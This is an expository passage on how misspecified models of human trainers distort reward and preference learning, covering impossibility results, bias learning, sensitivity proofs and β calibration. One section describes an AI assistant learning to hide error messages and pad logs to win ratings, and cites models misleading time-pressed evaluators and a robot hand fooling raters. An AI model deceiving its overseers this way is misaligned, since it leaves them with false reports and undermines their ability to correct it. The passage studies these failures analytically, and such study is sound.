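Models of regret, of the rater's beliefs about the learner and of individual raters remain mostly research topics. Longer conversations would make the first two more relevant, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues know of no widespread training on preferences over several turns. SABL infers a trainer's habits of staying silent, which don't arise in the standard procedure because a rater shown two answers has to pick one. These habits would matter for thumbs-up buttons, which users are free to ignore.

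## What happens when the model of the trainer is wrong

No person behaves exactly as a formula predicts, so every learner described so far uses a trainer model that is at least slightly wrong. This mismatch is called misspecification. Its effects range from a few wasted runs to a wrong policy that no amount of feedback will correct.

### Slow learning, false confidence and permanent doubt

Suppose a trainer who always responds misjudges one run in ten, but the designer has set the error rate at 0.4. An approval should multiply a direction's weight by 9 (0.9/0.1), but the learner multiplies it by only 1.5 (0.6/0.4). If the dog keeps practising with one rat until it is 95% sure of the direction, it needs ten net approvals instead of two. This wastes some of the trainer's time, but approval still counts in favour of the right direction, so the learner eventually learns it.

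An error rate that is correct on average can do more damage. Suppose one rat appears at the top end of the left edge, and the trainer, who sits at an angle to the screen, mistakes it for a rat on the top edge 70% of the time. The dog should run left, but the trainer approves of "up" whenever he makes this mistake. If he misjudges 5% of runs for the other eleven rats, the overall error rate is about 10%, which is the rate the learner assumes. After ten runs up, with seven approvals and three disapprovals, the weight of "up" has grown by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561, relative to each alternative. The learner now gives the wrong direction a probability of 99.95%. After 100 runs with the same proportion of approvals, the factor has 39 digits. SABL went wrong in the same way when it assumed the opposite of the trainer's feedback strategy.

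In other cases the feedback can't settle the question at all. Suppose a trainer approves whenever the dog runs left and disapproves of every other direction. They may want it to run left, or they may want it to run anywhere except left and have mixed up the two buttons. Both explanations predict every response perfectly, so Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. A learner that starts by assigning 99% probability to the buttons being the right way round will still assign 99% after a thousand runs.

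### Goals and biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned the problem of the mixed-up buttons into a general argument. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The person's policy π is the result of applying one to the other:

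p(R) = π

An observer who sees only the policy π can't work out the reward function R, even if they know π perfectly, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π.

Scientists often face several explanations that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair (p, R), and argue as follows:

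1. Any pair that explains the behaviour also provides a way to compute it, by applying p to R. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of π.
2. Given π, a few more lines of code are enough to build some absurd pairs. In one, the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. In another, the person's only desire at each moment is to do whatever they are doing. In a third, they hate everything they do and always choose what they hate most.
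3. These absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations available.
4. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward gives another pair that fits. It is about as short as the original, but the person now wants the opposite.

By this standard, the explanation that someone wants to protect their flowers and does so competently is no simpler than the explanation that they want the flowers trampled and consistently fail to make that happen.

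Armstrong and Mindermann also think a realistic account of a person is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to explain details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is informal. The formal part depends on the programming language, since someone could design one that gives the true pair a very short name, but it holds for any language in which the steps above take little code.

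Watching the person in more environments doesn't help either, because the planner can be any function. The extra environments that Larian and colleagues recommend reduce a different ambiguity, about which rewards a competent teacher has in mind. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the designer has to add "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they fall short, and that observation can't supply these. They point out that people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree, so people must share some such assumptions.

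The algorithms in this field already make such an assumption. SABL's designer sets the error rate below one half before training begins, which rules out a trainer who has mixed up the buttons. This is a safe assumption if someone has explained the buttons to the trainer, so the argument is a weaker objection to learning from praise than to learning from everyday behaviour, where nobody has agreed on what an action means. The argument still applies to subtler biases, because an error rate below one half does not rule out a trainer who misjudges one particular rat.

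### Learning the biases instead of assuming them

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) looked for the weakest assumptions that would get around the impossibility result. They give the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A program that instead attributes the behaviour to a taste for short-term pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they can enjoy writing it again.

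They first assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This doesn't exclude the pair with both signs reversed, so they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

A neural network represents the planner. It takes a map and a reward function as input and outputs a policy. Training on known rewards teaches the network to plan as the person does. In a new task, the program then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the reward until the policy matches the person's behaviour. If no rewards are known, the network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal planner, and the program then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

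The tests used 14 × 14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. There were twelve simulated demonstrators: one optimal, five with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each. The table shows how much reward a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
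|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal person | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Assumes a Boltzmann person | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learns the planner, some rewards known | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learns the planner, starting from near-optimal | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Learns the planner with no such start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planning instead of a network, no biases modelled | 96 | 48 | 72 |

In the fifth row, the program had neither of the two extra assumptions and learned almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted, as we would expect from the impossibility argument.

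Shah and colleagues were disappointed by the results, because they thought the network lost far more by planning only approximately than it gained by learning the demonstrators' biases. They based this judgement on the optimal demonstrator, for whom exact planning scored 98% and the learned planners about 87%. But exact planning had the correct model of that demonstrator. It did badly with noisy demonstrators, and the learned planners were well ahead over all twelve demonstrators. So for a designer who doesn't know how noisy people will be, the results are more encouraging than the paper's conclusion. The larger obstacle is the amount of data, since each experiment used 8,000 complete policies, more than any person could supply.

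### How much error reward inference tolerates

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that small errors in the model of the trainer can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner has to infer a reward parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, from that single choice. The person behaves exactly as the learner assumes, except that if θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval. If the interval is a trillionth wide, this changes only about one choice in a thousand. But if the observed choice falls in that interval, it is overwhelming evidence under the true model that θ is below 0.001, and the learner misses this because its model leaves out the exception.

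Hong and colleagues prove that when actions are continuous, any set of recorded choices could come from a person for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible, however small the error in the model of that person. The person's quirks would have to coincide with the choices that a researcher happens to record, which they consider unlikely in practice.

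They also proved a reassuring result:

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average model error

The model error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over the situations the person visits. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if making chocolate more valuable to someone lowers their chance of choosing vanilla, increasing chocolate's value further must never raise that chance. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this condition, even though it sounds natural.

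Hong and colleagues found that better models of the trainer gave better rewards in their experiments. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft, and often crashed because they didn't allow enough for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players. As they gradually moved the learner's model from near-optimal play to this imitation, the error in the inferred landing site fell. This was a fairly easy test, since the reward had only one unknown number and the model moved straight towards the truth. A designer who improves a model by guesswork may take a less direct route.

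*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* asks which errors are harmless when data are unlimited. Skalse and Abate (2022) found that the answer depends on what the learner assumes:

- If it assumes that people act optimally, it tolerates no misspecification at all.
- If it assumes the Boltzmann model, it still identifies the best policies as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. Someone who takes the best of three actions 40% of the time and the others 30% each would be good enough.
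- To rank all policies correctly, including poor ones, the Boltzmann learner needs a person who really follows the Boltzmann formula, although β can have any positive value.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions change the situation. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that a slightly wrong discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, however close it is to the true value.

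Two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour under one discount factor can lead to very different behaviour under another. Suppose we assign any number Φ to each square of a garden and add 0.99 × Φ(next square) − Φ(current square) to the reward for each step. For a person with a discount factor of 0.99, these additions cancel along every route, except for an amount that depends only on the starting square, so they don't change what the person does. For a person with a discount factor of 0.98, each step leaves a remainder of 0.01 × Φ(next square). If Φ is 1,000 at the flower bed, every visit there is worth an extra 10, far more than the ordinary rewards of 1.

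Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring the error as a distance between parameters. Doubling every reward moves the parameters a long way without changing any decision, while reversing the signs of very small rewards reverses every decision but hardly moves the parameters. Skalse and Abate also object to the assumption that exactly one reward function fits the data best, because this is usually false.

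The two sets of results are compatible because Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every possible reward function, including those with an enormous Φ, while Hong and colleagues assume bounded rewards and a unique answer. A designer who can rule out strange rewards in advance has more reason for optimism, as long as the true reward is not one of them. SABL with a separate table for each situation avoids the problem because it uses no discount factor.

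### Overestimating a person's reliability

A wrong β is harmless with unlimited data, but people give limited amounts of feedback. Suppose one of two answers is better by 1 point, the learner has no idea which, and a person chooses between them once. The table shows the results when the learner's β is right or wrong. Surprise is again −ln of the probability the learner assigns to the truth, so giving each answer a probability of 0.5 results in a surprise of 0.69.

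| Person's true β | β the learner assumes | Learner's confidence in the chosen answer | How often that answer is better | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 62% | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 99% | 62% | 1.89 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 62% | 99% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 5 | 99% | 99% | 0.04 |

A learner that underestimates the trainer's reliability fails to use most of the feedback, but it still performs better than chance. Overestimating the trainer's reliability is more harmful, because the learner then performs worse than it would have with no feedback.

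Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulated grids and gave short proofs of why it occurs. If the person never errs, the true reward is among the best explanations of their choices, whatever β the learner assumes. If the person's choice is worse than the best one by d, its probability under the true reward is at most e^(−βd). With d = 1, this limit is 0.37 for β = 1 and 0.00005 for β = 10, so a learner that assumes β = 10 will strongly favour some other reward under which the mistake is sensible. They recommend choosing a low β when in doubt.

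A better option is to measure β. Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated people a known reward, collected 20 pieces of feedback, and chose the β that best explained the feedback. When the people then gave five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward, the learner did nearly as well as one that knew the true β. Fitting β also helped with short-sighted people and with people who pay attention only to the most intense moments, even though neither group follows the Boltzmann formula. It didn't help with optimists, who overrate the chance of good outcomes. No single β fit them across different rewards, and in the extreme cases every reward explained their behaviour about equally badly.

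Underestimating people's reliability can hurt a learner that chooses between types of feedback. In one simulation, people were very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and very poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A learner that assumed β = 1 for both underrated the comparisons and chose worse questions as a result. A study of seven people, who demonstrated routes using deliberately slippery controls, was consistent with this. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations, made little difference for comparisons, and helped most when the learner could choose which to request. However, the sample was very small, and this type of calibration works only if people can convincingly pretend to want something.

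### Trainers who see only part of what happened

Even a careful, honest and consistent trainer can misjudge the learner if they can't see all of its behaviour. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem for RLHF in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages from its user.

Suppose a user who sees no message thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant did nothing (worth 0) and a 20% chance that it failed and hid the error. Also suppose a user who sees a brief log thinks success and hidden failure are equally likely.

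| What the assistant does | True value | Value the user assigns |
|---|---|---|
| Fails and shows the error | −5 | −5 |
| Fails and hides the error | −6 | −1.2 |
| Succeeds and writes a brief log | 6 | 0 |
| Succeeds and writes a long, detailed log | 5 | 5 |

Comparisons by this user teach the assistant two harmful habits: hiding its errors and writing long logs. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation, in which the user overestimates the result by more. The second is overjustification, in which the assistant accepts a worse result to keep the user from underestimating it. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

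Their general result concerns a person who follows the Boltzmann formula but applies it to what they believe happened. Standard RLHF then finds the policy that looks best to that person. If what happened fully determines what the person sees, and that policy isn't truly the best one, the policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The result would not hold for an observer who knew exactly which policy the assistant was following, because they could judge it correctly without seeing anything.

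There is evidence that this happens outside toy examples. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into thinking that the models' answers and programs were better than they were. In an older case, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball sometimes just hovered between the ball and the camera, and people approved because they thought it had grasped the ball.

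If the learner knows what people believe, it can correct for this. In the software example, the user rates an empty screen at −1.2 and believes there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure. If x is the value of a hidden failure, then 0.2x + 0.8 × 0 = −1.2, so x = −6, and the assistant should show its errors. But the learner must also know that doing nothing is worth 0, perhaps because the user has rated a case where they could see that nothing had happened. Otherwise the equation has two unknowns. Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can disappear entirely or be large enough to allow arbitrarily bad policies, depending on the case.

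A wrong model of the user's beliefs can bring the original problem back. If the learner's model has the user suspecting a hidden failure 40% of the time, the learner calculates x = −3 and rates hiding an error above showing it.

Lang and Forré use features, such as "the hand grasped the ball", to describe what a person believes happened, because nobody could write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. The value of an outcome is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the person likes that feature. Feedback depends on the features the person believes are present, so if they approve of a hovering hand because they believe it grasped the ball, their approval should count in favour of grasping. The learner can work out the value of every outcome if the combinations of features that people believe they see span all the combinations that can occur.

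Lang and Forré also show that a model is good enough if it can express everything the true model could and is itself free of ambiguity, even if it doesn't match the person's own concepts exactly. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models. The work is entirely theoretical, and the suggestion relies on those representations containing the concepts people use, in a form simple enough to translate.

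### Four remedies

The most direct remedy is a richer model of the trainer. Besides removing errors, it can sometimes use a known bias to infer what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, gives the example of someone near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person walks away whatever the rewards are worth, so their behaviour reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the one they prefer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's behaviour stays the same over time, and infers what someone wants while they are still learning how to get it.

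Richer models have drawbacks too. As Milli and Dragan found with demonstrations, a model that predicts people better doesn't always lead to better inferences about what they want. Adding possible biases to the model also adds explanations that fit the same data, which worsens the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

A second approach is to keep several models and use the feedback to choose between them, as I-SABL does with feedback strategies. This works if one of the models is roughly right, but none is for the trainer who misjudges the rat in the corner. Suppose the learner considers an error rate of 0.3 as well as 0.1, and settles on 0.3 because it fits the feedback on that rat better. After ten runs up, the odds for "up" over "left" are 30 to 1 instead of 6,561 to 1. The learner is now less confident in "up", which is the wrong action, but after 100 runs the odds for it still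 reach about 500 trillion to 1.

Now suppose the learner also considers the true explanation, that the trainer wants "left" but mistakes which edge the rat is on 70% of the time. This fits the feedback exactly as well as a trainer who wants "up" and makes the same mistake 30% of the time. The learner was confident in the wrong answer before, and now it is correctly unsure. More of the same feedback can't resolve its doubt, but it can look for other evidence, such as the opinion of a second trainer who sits directly in front of the screen.

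The program can check whether its model fits the feedback, without a list of alternatives prepared in advance. If the model assumes an error rate of 0.1 and the learner rates "up" as most likely to be right, it should get about 10 disapprovals in 100 runs up. The chance of getting 30 or more is about 1 in 40 million, so that many would be good reason to suspect the model. But the learner can become falsely confident before this check is useful. After ten runs with three disapprovals, it already assigns "up" a probability of 99.95%, yet three or more disapprovals would occur 7% of the time even if the model were correct. A designer could limit the learner's confidence until it has enough feedback for a meaningful check.

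Some robots already flag human input that none of their hypotheses explains. Others look for features of the task that the person's teaching has left undetermined. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses such a diagnosis to choose which comparisons to ask for next, so the robot seeks the missing information instead of waiting for more teaching. No check of fit can detect that a person has mixed up the buttons, because the wrong explanation fits the feedback perfectly.

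The remaining option is to change what people do so that the model becomes correct. The mildest way is to show them more, such as the full record of what the software assistant did. People can still judge as they like, but Lang and colleagues expect complete records to become too long for anyone to read as assistants take on more complex work.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues go further and train people to judge by the quantity that the learner assumes. This may distort what people want to say. Most people would surely prefer a clip of the dog walking two steps towards the door to one of it walking two steps away, but someone trained to judge by summed reward should call them equal if every step carries the same penalty. Their answers would fit the model perfectly, but the learner could infer less from them than from the answers they would have given without training. Training the same person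 to judge by regret would preserve the preference, so the harm depends on which model the designer chooses.

Teaching people how to give feedback is defensible because every feedback system needs some conventions, and telling people which button means "good" doesn't distort their opinions. But even simple instructions can make feedback worse. The Pac-Man volunteers whom Cederborg and colleagues told that silence would count as approval gave less useful labels than those told the opposite. In a task with a known reward, researchers can detect this by checking whether the learner learns a worse policy. When only the person knows what they want, it is much harder to tell whether training has helped them express their preferences or taught them to give the expected answers.
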